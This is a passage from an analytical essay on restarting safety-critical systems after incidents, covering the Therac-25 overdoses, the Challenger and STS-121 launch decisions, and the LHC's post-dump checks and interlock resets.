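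AECL's engineers suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm found no grounding problem and reported that the machine did not appear capable of giving anyone a shock. Hager checked the calibration again, and the machine went back into service on 7 April. Leveson and Turner attribute that decision to the centre, but Leveson's later version of the account, *Medical Devices*, attributes it to Hager. Neither version mentions a review group or a written restart criterion. Current guidance from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) also makes the medical physicist responsible for deciding how much testing an accelerator needs after a fault. That seems reasonable, but the physicist's judgement is limited by the information the manufacturer provides.

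On 11 April the same operator was treating a man for skin cancer on his face. She made the same mistake, corrected it the same way, and got Malfunction 54. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise, ran in and found him moaning for help. He died on 1 May.

### Reproducing the fault

Hager took the machine out of service at once and began his own investigation with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. According to Rose, they stayed at the console that Friday evening and retyped the prescription for hours until Malfunction 54 appeared. The error depended on how fast they edited the entry, and Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will.

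The program took about 8 seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam. For most of that time, a flaw made it miss any change that the operator both started and finished. If she corrected "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within those 8 seconds, the beam kept its X-ray settings. But a separate part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and apparently no part of the software checked that the beam settings matched the turntable position.

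Hager first measured about 804 rads, then realised that his instrument had reached its limit. After adjusting it he put the dose at over 4,000 rads, and AECL later measured 25,000. The machine's own radiation detectors also read low at very high doses, so the screen had shown an underdose and pressing "P" had seemed sensible. A second person checking the screen would have seen the same false reading.

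In April, AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. The engineers who failed to reproduce it in March had probably typed carefully and therefore too slowly.

The Therac-20 had the same flaw. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses and breakers on that machine tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the trips to unusual ways of editing the entries. The protective circuits had kept the beam off every time, so the flaw that killed patients in Texas had been only a nuisance at the school. People there had lived with this warning since the school got the machine.

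### Hamilton: a repair without a diagnosis

After the Hamilton overdose AECL had also failed to reproduce the fault, but it did name a suspected cause, a brief failure in one of the three small switches that the computer used to track the turntable. Engineers deliberately wired in this failure and found weaknesses in the design. They changed the switch system to tolerate one failure, and AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

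The changes were probably worth making. But simulating a switch failure shows only that such a failure could confuse the computer, and AECL admitted in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. The 100,000-fold figure was also misleading about the whole machine's safety. If the switches had accounted for half the risk of an overdose, making them 100,000 times safer would only halve the total risk. For the whole machine to improve that much, the switches must have accounted for at least 99.999 per cent of the risk, and nobody had shown what share they accounted for.

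The figure misled staff at Yakima, where the machine received the changes in September 1985. In December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned after such an improvement. They X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. When they asked AECL, it said that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the injury. Although the hospital concluded that the cause was unknown, it went on using the machine as before.

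### What a failure to reproduce shows

Failing to reproduce a fault is good evidence that a machine is safe only if the tests would probably have produced the fault had it been there. Suppose reviewers start with even odds that a machine has a dangerous fault. If their test would catch such a fault nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to about 9 per cent (0.1 divided by 1.1). If it would catch the fault only one time in a hundred, the probability is still almost 50 per cent. The tests at Tyler in March were probably closer to the second case, since nobody knew then that the speed of data entry mattered.

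Running more ordinary treatments would not have solved this. According to Rose, the Marietta machine had given 20,000 treatments before its first known overdose. Similarly, 35 successful trips could not rule out a rare fault in Salem's breakers.

The other two tests at Tyler were sound, but neither established what had hurt the patient. Calibration showed only that the machine gave the right dose when its settings agreed with each other. The outside firm's report made an electric shock an unlikely cause, which should have worried the centre more, because something had hurt the patient and radiation was now the obvious candidate. Instead, each clean result seems to have made the centre more confident.

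What should the restart criterion have been? Much of this is easier to see in hindsight, but some of it was available in March:

- The operator repeats her own keystrokes at her normal speed, with a radiation detector in place of the patient.
- AECL explains what Malfunction 54 means, and how a patient could be burned while the screen shows an underdose.
- Doctors rule out a radiation injury, which may take weeks to show.
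- If the cause is still unknown, the machine gets a protective device that does not depend on the suspect software, and people test it by trying to cause an overdose.

Vermont Yankee's rule for unexplained reactor trips would also have kept the machine off, because it did not allow a restart without a known cause after an event that had done physical damage. A promise to repair the intercom and stop pressing "P" would not have been enough, since the overdose of 11 April happened before the operator had any error message to clear.

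The last item on the list would have taken longest, and patients needed treatment in the meantime. Gordon Symonds of Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau told Rose that forbidding use of the machine meant telling a patient "you can't have your treatment". This objection is serious, but weaker where a clinic can send patients elsewhere.

### What the regulator and the users demanded

In a letter on 15 April, AECL told users to remove the cap of the cursor-up key, tape over its contacts, and continue treating patients. The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May, objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and demanded a corrective action plan. AECL first offered to turn all the numbered malfunctions into suspensions, then proposed keeping the pause for some dose-rate and beam faults. The FDA rejected that proposal, and AECL conceded in December.

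None of these corrections had reached Yakima by 17 January 1987, when its machine gave a patient 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL's tests again found nothing wrong with the machine. After a week of checking the hardware, and nine months after learning that software had caused the Tyler overdoses, the company examined the software and found a different flaw that the tests had missed. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through one routine, and at zero the program skipped its check of the turntable. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident too.

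In February the FDA had AECL recommend that clinics stop routine use until the full plan was in place, and Canada's government did the same. Clinics could still treat a patient whose need outweighed the risk. An FDA director wrote that his agency could not find every way the software might fail, so it now demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable.

The machine's users met AECL and the regulators in Toronto in March. Rose reports that the physicists passed a resolution calling for a hardware solution regardless of any changes to the software. They also complained that nobody independent had evaluated the software and that the machine printed no audit trail. Leveson and Turner consider an audit trail essential, because without one investigators often cannot tell whether a sensor, the program or a motor was at fault. AECL's representative replied that the computer lacked the memory for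 an audit trail and that users could not see the source code. He said two outside experts had reviewed the software, but could not name them.

The FDA approved the plan in May, subject to final test results and an independent safety analysis. When the results arrived, a reviewer noticed that the data appeared to show that the fix for the Tyler fault did not work. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form wrongly, and promised to repeat the test. Someone at AECL should have noticed the problem before sending the results.

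The final plan of July 1987 turned every interruption related to dose measurement into a suspension. It also added a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a separate sensor for the turntable. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985. Edward Miller of the FDA admitted that there might be more software faults, but was confident that the new protections would prevent catastrophic results.

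Yakima tested that claim before using its machine again. Its physicist, David Judd, and an AECL representative fired the beam into plastic on the treatment table and tried to cause an accident. They disconnected the safety mechanisms one by one, reactivated the cursor key and reloaded the old software, but the monitor that measured each pulse still shut the machine down. The staff at Tyler refused to use their machine whatever changes AECL made, and the centre returned it for a refund.

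## The Space Shuttle: written approval under pressure and over dissent

The clinic in Tyler seems to have put its Therac-25 back into service without a review group or a written restart criterion. NASA had four levels of review and a list of launch criteria when it launched the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets had advised waiting for warmer weather. A joint in one booster leaked hot gas, and 73 seconds after launch the shuttle broke up with seven people aboard, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts. Twenty years later, NASA's safety chief and chief engineer voted against launching Discovery, and this time the head of the agency heard their reasons before he approved the launch.

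### A scrub and a cold forecast

The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, by the commission William Rogers chaired (the Rogers Commission), describes how a launch normally gained approval. Contractors certified their parts of the shuttle in writing to project managers at NASA's centres, who formed Level III. Those managers reported to the shuttle programme manager at Level II. About two weeks before launch, the head of space flight chaired a final review at Level I. From 48 hours before launch, a Mission Management Team dealt with anything new.

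A scrub, or cancelled countdown, is a minor kind of halt. The team scrubbed Challenger's launch at 12:36 on 27 January because of high crosswinds, then asked everyone whether they could launch the next morning. Nobody objected. At 14:00 the team discussed a forecast of about 11 hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit (around −5°C). They considered how the cold would affect the launch pad's drains, fire suppression system and emergency eyewash water, but not how it would affect the boosters.

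Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer in Utah, heard the forecast that afternoon and were alarmed. They arranged a teleconference for that evening with Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where the shuttle stood, and Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA.

### The teleconference

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, one as a backup. At ignition, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rubber had a fraction of a second to fill the gap. Cold rubber is stiffer and responds more slowly. In Thiokol's bench tests, an O-ring at 100°F (38°C) kept contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes.

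Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, also described the coldest launch until then, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had got past the main O-ring in two of the joints between segments and turned the grease behind it jet black. The forecast temperature for Challenger's launch time was 26°F (−3°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings below 53°F.

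The case had weaknesses. Soot had also passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The 53°F limit was only the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, not one at which the seals were known to fail.

George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which in effect gave Thiokol a veto. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, objected that the company was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said NASA might have to wait until April to launch under such a rule.

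Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy, testified that NASA had directed it to reassess the data, but Mulloy denied this. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. They reasoned that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the backup would be in position if it didn't.

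At about 23:00, Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, read out the new recommendation from a notepad. A manager at Kennedy asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

McDonald refused to sign the approval, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. Mulloy later testified that he did not know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such documents anyway. The fax carried one valid signature, so a recipient could not tell from it that McDonald had refused. McDonald went on arguing for a delay, and said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The managers told him that it was not his concern, but that they would pass on his points as advice.

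### Proving that it would fail

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, its managers tried instead to prove that the booster would not work, and they couldn't. Boisjoly had the same impression. Thiokol's final position was that the temperature data were inconclusive. That would normally have been a reason to delay when the data concerned a critical seal, but with the burden of proof reversed, Thiokol recommended launching.

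Even engineers who were right about the danger could not have met this demand. As the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out during the hearings, a proof that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

Better use of the old flight data would have helped, though. The managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place at temperatures from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission also looked at the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about one in 300.

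From the first of those cold flights onwards, NASA tested the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which blew holes in the putty protecting the O-rings and probably caused more damage at any temperature. Six of the 15 flights after this change had damage, and the same calculation for those flights alone gives about one in 90. This suggests that calling the data "inconclusive" understated the link between cold and damage, though it does not prove that a joint would fail at 31°F, the joint's temperature at Challenger's launch.

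### What the senior managers never heard

Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II, at about 23:30. They discussed the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in rough seas, but not the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-rings a Level III issue that Level III had resolved. At 05:00 he told Marshall's director about Thiokol's concern and its resolution, and the director saw the fax. But the director was not among the people deciding on the launch, and he told none of them.

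The launch director, the head of space flight and Aldrich all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have waited for the temperature to reach 53°F. Officials at the two senior levels also did not know that Marshall had formally made the O-ring damage a reason to withhold approval, or that Mulloy had waived this restriction for six flights in a row. A readiness report like the Department of Energy's, which has a section for minority opinions, would have given the engineers somewhere to record their objection.

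Rockwell, which built the orbiter, objected less directly the next morning. It worried that ice on the launch pad might damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. The president of its space division, in California, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. One of them told the Mission Management Team that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly, and NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal. The Commission found that the statement was ambiguous and that ice had not caused the accident. It also criticised NASA for again appearing to want proof that launching was dangerous. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, said that in his experience people at a launch conference have to answer "go" or "no-go" and can't answer "maybe".

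### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of why the managers had no temperature limit for such an important seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that they had gradually come to regard a departure from the design as normal, without knowingly breaking the rules. She called this process the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers study a sign of danger, and reviewers find a reason to accept it. After the shuttle flies safely, they judge the next case against the damage they have already accepted.

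The Commission's record of the O-rings follows this pattern closely. Nobody originally expected hot gas to touch them at all.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed. | A Marshall engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol did not expect significant problems. |
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a main O-ring. | Nobody reported it at the Level I review for the next flight. |
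| December 1982 | Marshall accepted that the backup might not seal once the joint had opened. | NASA waived its requirement for a backup in March 1983. |
| February 1984 | Two main O-rings came back eroded. | Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. An O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, so flights continued. |
| January 1985 | On the coldest flight so far, gas passed four main O-rings, two of them in nozzle joints, and heat reached a backup. | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". |
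| April 1985 | In the joint at a booster's nozzle, the main O-ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup lost 0.032 inches. | Marshall imposed a launch constraint in July, and Mulloy waived it for every later flight. |

The margin in 1984 was about 5 per cent, and a year later an O-ring lost almost twice the supposed maximum. NASA said that putty had hidden a faulty O-ring during the leak test, and that a test at higher pressure would catch this. That explanation was plausible, as the separate explanations for Salem's breaker failures had been. But the astronaut Sally Ride, who sat on the Commission, told Mulloy that the result should have made him doubt the analysis of the other joints too.

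The launch constraint should have forced a decision before every flight, but the man responsible for having the boosters ready could waive it himself. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problems in NASA's tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When asked why, the engineer who drafted the request answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January an entry in the system recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy told the Commission that the entry was an error, but because of it Challenger's reviewers received no reminder of the problem.

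### Schedule pressure and groupthink

Other explanations put more weight on pressure to launch. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer, and Mulloy's remark about April also suggests such pressure. But NASA had cancelled a launch that same day because of wind, and schedule pressure alone does not explain why managers would stop for wind and not for cold O-rings. Vaughan's account does, because managers had come to accept O-ring damage as a condition of flying, while wind was an established reason to stop.

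Her account is weaker on the private discussion. Thiokol's engineers had accepted some damage in ordinary weather, but they would not accept a launch in this cold, and at first their managers agreed with them. Two hours later the temperature data were the same, but the managers now knew their customer, NASA, was appalled. Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him, while Lund said they made him wonder what he had missed.

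Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a close-knit group suppressing its doubts for the sake of agreement. It may explain the silence when the manager at Kennedy asked for objections, but it doesn't fit the discussion in Utah, where Boisjoly and Thompson objected at length and four other people then made the decision. Encouraging Boisjoly and Thompson to speak up would have changed nothing. A poll of every named reviewer might have made a difference if Aldrich had received the count.

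### Returning to flight after Columbia

In February 2003, Columbia broke up over Texas during re-entry, and its crew died. At launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken the left wing's leading edge, which let hot air in to melt the wing from inside during the return. The investigation board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before flying again.

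NASA appointed an outside group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to judge whether it had done so. In June 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group (2005) found that NASA had met the intent of 12 recommendations. It had not fully met the other three:

- NASA had not stopped the tank from shedding dangerous debris.
- It had not made the orbiter tough enough to withstand that debris.
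- It had no practicable way to repair the orbiter's heat protection in space. The group reached this view by a slim margin, after disagreeing about how much testing a repair method needed.

The group declined to say whether the next flight would be safe, because only NASA could accept the remaining risk. This made the 15 recommendations weaker than restart criteria, since NASA could launch without meeting three of them. One argument for allowing this was that a strict rule would have grounded the shuttle for good, because the board had asked NASA to eliminate all debris from the tank, which proved impossible.

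Seven members were more critical in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They objected that when a mandatory task proved difficult, NASA turned it into a goal, which "sends a strong message to everyone that nothing is mandatory". They described managers who set launch dates before they understood the work, and a project that listed unmet requirements in a separate document to avoid requesting waivers. The two chairmen still thought the shuttle was safer than in 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go*.

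The seven wrote their observations before the next launch, but the report containing them came out on 17 August 2005, after Discovery had flown in July. During that launch the tank lost another large piece of foam, from a long ramp that shielded its pipes and cables from the airflow, but the piece missed the orbiter. The Task Group had warned a month before the launch that the tank might still shed pieces large enough to do significant damage.

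NASA also created an Independent Technical Authority in the chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's management. The programme could no longer waive a technical requirement on its own, as Mulloy had done with the O-rings, and the people who judged the waiver were not responsible for the programme's budget or launch dates. A separate engineering centre carried out independent assessments. The Task Group approved of the plan but found that some people inside NASA still resisted it. NASA rejected the board's advice to have the safety offices at its field centres report directly to headquarters, and the group had some sympathy with that decision.

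### Two votes against Discovery

NASA removed the long ramps before the next flight, STS-121, but 34 brackets on the tank were still covered with foam, up to two pounds (0.9 kg) on each. These coverings, called ice/frost ramps, kept ice from forming on the brackets and breaking off. Engineers tried a smaller design, but a large chunk blew off it in a wind tunnel. The old design lost only a little foam in a similar test, so NASA kept it, according to Spaceflight Now.

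Engineers knew that cracks could form beneath thick foam, but could not explain why larger pieces had not come off in flight. Many rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning that the foam would probably destroy a shuttle at some point in the programme's remaining flights (Harwood, 2006, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*).

About 250 people attended the two-day readiness review. On 17 June 2006 Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, polled the board. Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, were "no-go", and everyone else was "go". In *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*, Harwood (2006) describes the handwritten notes that both men added to the certificate of flight readiness. They feared that foam could destroy the orbiter, but did not oppose the decision to launch, because the crew of a damaged shuttle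 could wait in the space station for rescue. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said that NASA should redesign the ramps before the mission, but that the crew could return safely.

Michael Griffin, NASA's Administrator, gave his reasons at a press conference, recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). The shuttle had flown 114 times without a loss due to these ramps, so he doubted that a loss was "probable" over the next 16 flights. He said fallen foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the crew could shelter in the station while NASA attempted a repair, sent Atlantis or asked Russia for help. He accepted a risk to the programme, which he would not wish to continue after another major accident. But the shuttle had to finish building the station before retiring in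 2010, and waiting would use up that time. Gerstenmaier added that any new ramp would bring its own risks while nobody understood the failure, and that NASA almost needed to fly to learn more.

If the ramps had had an even chance of destroying a shuttle within 16 flights, the chance of 114 flights without such a loss would have been less than 1 per cent. So Griffin was probably right that a loss was less likely than not. But the record is also compatible with a risk of about 2.6 per cent per flight, which would give a one in twenty chance of 114 flights without such a loss and about a one in three chance of a loss within 16 flights.

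The tank had also changed. *NASA Clears Foam Debris Issue for Next Shuttle Flight* reports that Wayne Hale, the programme manager, called the removal of the long ramps the largest structural change to the shuttle launch system since its first flight. Data from the old tank may not have applied to the new one, much as 24 launches in milder weather had shown little about a launch near freezing.

Griffin's argument about the crew depended on cameras detecting the damage, the station supporting the extra people, and Atlantis, presumably with the same kind of ramps, arriving safely. The Task Group had thought the shelter on the station was workable, but warned that the cameras might miss some damage. Griffin admitted that he would have had to think harder about sending a crew without the shelter.

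### Dissent without a veto

The 2006 review succeeded in informing the person who made the decision. Hale thought the danger was too great for a programme manager to accept alone, so he took it to the agency's leaders, whereas Mulloy had kept the O-ring problem at Level III. The dissenters signed their names next to their reasons, and the press questioned Griffin the same day. Gerstenmaier said opinions had not divided neatly between engineers and managers. Griffin said he had not tried to sway anyone and that he wanted people to point out flaws in his reasoning.

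But the objectors could not stop either launch themselves. In 1986 Thiokol could have stopped it by repeating its first answer, because Hardy had promised not to overrule the company. In 2006 Griffin treated the votes of the safety chief and chief engineer as advice, and said that only the Administrator decides. If either of them had held a veto, Discovery would have stayed on the ground. Vetoes also cause unnecessary stops, however, and people who write rules for AI training runs face the same trade-off.

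Voting "no-go" on a launch without opposing it is odd, but it can be honest if the dissenters used the vote to give their technical judgement about the orbiter and the note to accept someone else's decision about the programme. The case is also a mild test of the system, because both dissenters believed that the crew would survive. It doesn't show what NASA would have done if they had believed otherwise.

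The decision to fly weakened NASA's risk categories. Spaceflight Now reported that Discovery was the first shuttle to fly with a system NASA had formally classed as an "unacceptable risk". Hale thought the agency could accept the danger for a limited number of flights while engineers redesigned the ramps. If so, NASA should have given the category a different name or set a firm limit on the number of flights. Otherwise the next exception becomes easier to approve, as happened with the O-rings.

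Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely. This is weak evidence that Griffin was right, because even at a risk of 2.6 per cent, about 97 flights in 100 would land safely.

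## The Large Hadron Collider after a beam dump

Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, set operating limits in advance, and computers apply them every time the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) stops. Challenger's managers, by contrast, spent an evening arguing about a temperature limit that nobody had set beforehand. The LHC's protection systems removed circulating beams about 3,500 times in the first three years of running, according to CERN's *Proceedings of the 2013 MPP Workshop* (2014). That was too many for a committee to review one by one. CERN's Machine Protection Panel (MPP) handles slower decisions, such as how quickly the LHC returns to full intensity after a long shutdown.

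### Energy in the beams and the magnets

The LHC sends two beams of protons in opposite directions round a 26.7 km ring about 100 m underground and collides them inside detectors. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (Wenninger, 2016) gives the design energy of each beam as 360 megajoules, the energy of about 80 kg of explosives. The magnets that steer the beams store more, about 1,000 megajoules in each of the ring's eight arcs.

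These superconducting magnets work at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. About 10 millijoules of heat per cubic centimetre can make one quench, meaning it loses its superconductivity. A full beam stores 36 billion times as much energy as those 10 millijoules.

Some 4,000 detectors around the ring measure protons escaping from the beam, and other devices monitor the magnets, the vacuum and other equipment. If any of them detects a dangerous condition, the beam interlock system triggers a dump. Fast magnets called kickers push the beam out of the ring towards a 10-metre block of carbon, the only part of the LHC that can absorb it. Other kickers spread the beam over the block, because a concentrated beam could drill a hole several metres deep. The whole process can take about three turns of the ring, or 270 microseconds, which is faster than any operator could act.

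### From the dump to the next injection

A dump also blocks injection, the transfer of new beam from the smaller accelerator that feeds the LHC. A timing signal makes each system freeze its recent time-stamped measurements. About 20 systems then send up to 3,000 files to two servers in different places, and both store every file.

*The LHC Post Mortem Analysis Framework*, by Zerlauth, Oyvind Andreassen and colleagues, describes software that analyses the data about 30 seconds after the dump and again after about eight minutes, when the slower systems have sent theirs. Some modules examine a single system, while others compare several to find out what happened first. For example, a quench can cause beam losses, and both can trigger a dump, so the program needs the times and locations of both to tell the cause from the consequence. In September 2008 a prototype traced the first emergency dump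 of a stored beam to a faulty water-cooling circuit within ten minutes.

The engineer in charge of the shift sees a summary of the checks and a list of recommended actions, and must confirm the result before the next injection. *Post Mortem System* (Chetvertkova, 2015) shows that the answer to "Safe for injection?" is the logical AND of three modules' results, so a negative result from any one module makes the answer no.

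Separate software, the external post-operational check (XPOC), examines the dump system itself. It compares the current pulse in each kicker, the trigger signals and the beam losses with limits, some of which depend on the beam's energy and intensity. A dump can succeed even when a backup has failed, so XPOC also looks for failed backups. CERN wants the dump system to be "as good as new" before each fill (the cycle from injection to dump).

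Suppose the system has two trigger paths, and each breaks once in 1,000 fills on average. If staff check and repair both after every fill, the chance that both break in the same fill at least once in 100 fills is about 1 in 10,000. If nobody checks, the chance that both are broken after 100 fills is about 0.9 per cent, or about 90 times higher. Staff find these silent failures through the checks after a dump. The dump system had three of them in 2012 while operators were running it from the control room.

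### Who may release the lock

At first, checking the XPOC result was one task in the sequence that prepares the LHC for beam, and operators could skip it. In *Experience with the LBDS XPOC-Checks*, Uythoven (2009) worried that they might do so "out of convenience", because the task often failed for reasons unrelated to the dump system. He concluded that a software lock was necessary. Since then, a failed check has triggered a lock that stops injection, and only someone whose computer account has the role required for the failed module can reset it.

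The rules below combine those described by Wenninger, by Uythoven and by Giulia Papotti, who presented the operators' view at the 2013 workshop.

| Result after a dump | Who can clear it |
|---|---|
| Post-mortem analysis finds no critical problem | The shift crew, by signing the result |
| Post-mortem analysis finds a critical problem | A machine protection expert |
| XPOC fails because intensity or beam-loss data are missing, or the bunches do not match the expected pattern | The shift crew |
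| XPOC fails on kicker pulses or trigger synchronisation | A dump-system expert |
| A kicker fails its own internal check | Someone resetting the equipment itself |

This is an improvement on the Therac-25, whose "P" key cleared dangerous and harmless pauses alike. But separation of duties is weak, because the experts often clear systems they look after themselves, and Wenninger notes that the expert for a system generally also carries out its tests. Machine protection experts do re-examine every dump from above injection energy within a few days, independently of the operators. That is soon enough to notice a slow trend, but the LHC may have dumped its beams many times by then.

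Papotti reported that when magnet protection triggered a dump, the expert on call often told the crew that the reason was unclear but the protection had worked, so they could carry on while the analysis followed. Vermont Yankee's procedure allowed a similar restart after an unexplained reactor trip, but under stricter conditions.

### A kicker pulse outside its limits

In 2008 several of the kickers that extract the beam began to fail the XPOC. Magnin, Baggiolini and colleagues report in *External Post-Operational Checks for the LHC Beam Dumping System* that the cause was a badly connected trigger cable. Under the rules just described, the same fault would be handled in the following steps.

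The beam lands in the carbon block as intended. The software then measures the delay, rise time and strength of each kicker's pulse, and finds one outside the limits that engineers set during calibration. It records the result in a database and closes the lock. The engineer in charge cannot reset this kind of failure, so they call a dump-system expert.

The expert compares the pulse with pulses from earlier dumps. In 2008 this comparison was decisive because it showed that the kickers were gradually getting worse, which a single reading could not have shown. Someone then has to find and repair the cable. Uythoven wanted experts to understand every anomaly before giving approval, and thought they might need a few test dumps with a beam too weak to do damage.

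The expert resets the lock once satisfied. The permanent record includes the measurements, an automatic entry in the electronic logbook, and comments on the dump from the engineer in charge and a machine protection expert.

Even then, operators cannot immediately inject a full beam. The interlocks allow only a weak bunch of protons into an empty ring, and they allow a stronger one only while some beam is already circulating. The weak bunch is a safe final test because it cannot damage anything if a magnet has the wrong setting.

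### False blocks and missed faults

In 2012 and early 2013 the XPOC reported 430 errors, but 211 of them were false: the dump system had behaved correctly. Of the false errors, 111 occurred because an operator had emptied the list of expected bunches just before a dump, and most of the rest involved missing data. Operators could clear about 90 per cent of the false errors themselves, but a CERN engineer still complained that they spent "way too much time" on them.

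Papotti warned that a lock that closes too often loses its effectiveness. Uythoven (2010), in *Beam Dumping System*, admitted that false results annoyed everyone, but still wanted experts, not operators, to do the reset because the system was so critical to safety. He was probably right about the kickers. Missing data are harder to classify, because without beam-loss readings nobody can be sure that the dump was clean. After one dump in which a magnet quenched, the analysis lacked beam-position data and could not show whether the beam had moved off course. Making the data arrive reliably seems better than letting operators get used to their absence.

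False dumps, which are distinct from false blocks, occur when a fault in the protection system itself ends a fill. They ended 196 of the 1,443 fills that went above injection energy between 2010 and 2012, or about 14 per cent. In 2012 the seven main protection systems had over 250 faults, which took more than 360 hours to repair, though some repairs were done while the LHC was stopped anyway.

The published record of missed faults is more worrying, although none led to serious damage. The dump system had two trigger cards so that it would still work if one failed, but both drew power from the same 12-volt supply. In 2012, engineers preparing a review of the power supplies realised that if this one failed, neither card would respond and the beam would stay in the ring. They stopped the LHC until they had installed a device to monitor the supply. The XPOC could not have revealed this flaw,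 because the supply had never failed. The calculation about two trigger paths doesn't apply either, since it assumes that they fail independently. For the next shutdown, CERN planned to put the cards in separate crates and add a direct link from the interlock system to the kickers.

Another fault went unnoticed for nearly two months. In September 2012 CERN changed how it focused the beams on their way to the LHC but did not adjust the absorbers that protect the ring from a badly aimed injection. Staff discovered the mistake on 19 November and stopped physics operation to correct it. Papotti counted it among the faults that only an expert could detect.

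An independent measurement can reveal a fault that other checks miss. After a maintenance stop, a wrong setting made the kickers fire one turn too early in a test mode. Their pulses and triggers looked normal, and the monitors registered no losses. Only a camera image taken near the carbon block showed that the beam was in the wrong place. In the version of the system that Magnin and colleagues described, the module that analysed this image was still being tested, and its result did not count towards the overall verdict.

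Experts sometimes let the dump system run in a degraded state, for example by masking a fault or widening a limit in the XPOC. The workshop's account of the dump system reported that operators couldn't clearly see when this had happened, and called for written procedures.

Four members of CERN's machine protection team also judged that safety "certainly degraded" towards the end of the three-year run. They blamed schedule pressure, routine and fatigue, among other things. The people coordinating the machine had to both maximise its performance and protect it, so the four proposed that a protection expert should always be on call to advise them.

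### The accident of September 2008

The worst accident in the LHC's history happened with no beam in the ring. On 19 September 2008, nine days after the first beams circulated, engineers were raising the current in a chain of 154 magnets, the last step in commissioning it. At 8,700 amperes, a badly soldered joint between two magnets failed. The protection system switched off the power as designed, but an electric arc punctured the vessel holding the liquid helium. The escaping helium pushed magnets off their supports. The accident damaged about 700 metres of the accelerator, and CERN had to remove 53 magnets.

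A few days earlier, at 7,000 amperes, part of the same arc had warmed by up to 0.04 degrees. Engineers noticed this only when they reviewed the records after the accident. The warming corresponded to a resistance of about 220 billionths of an ohm, some 600 times that of a good joint. At that current, such a resistance would have produced about 11 watts of heat. As with Salem's printout, the warning was on record before the system ran again, but here engineers could have recognized it only if someone had already decided how much warming was too much.

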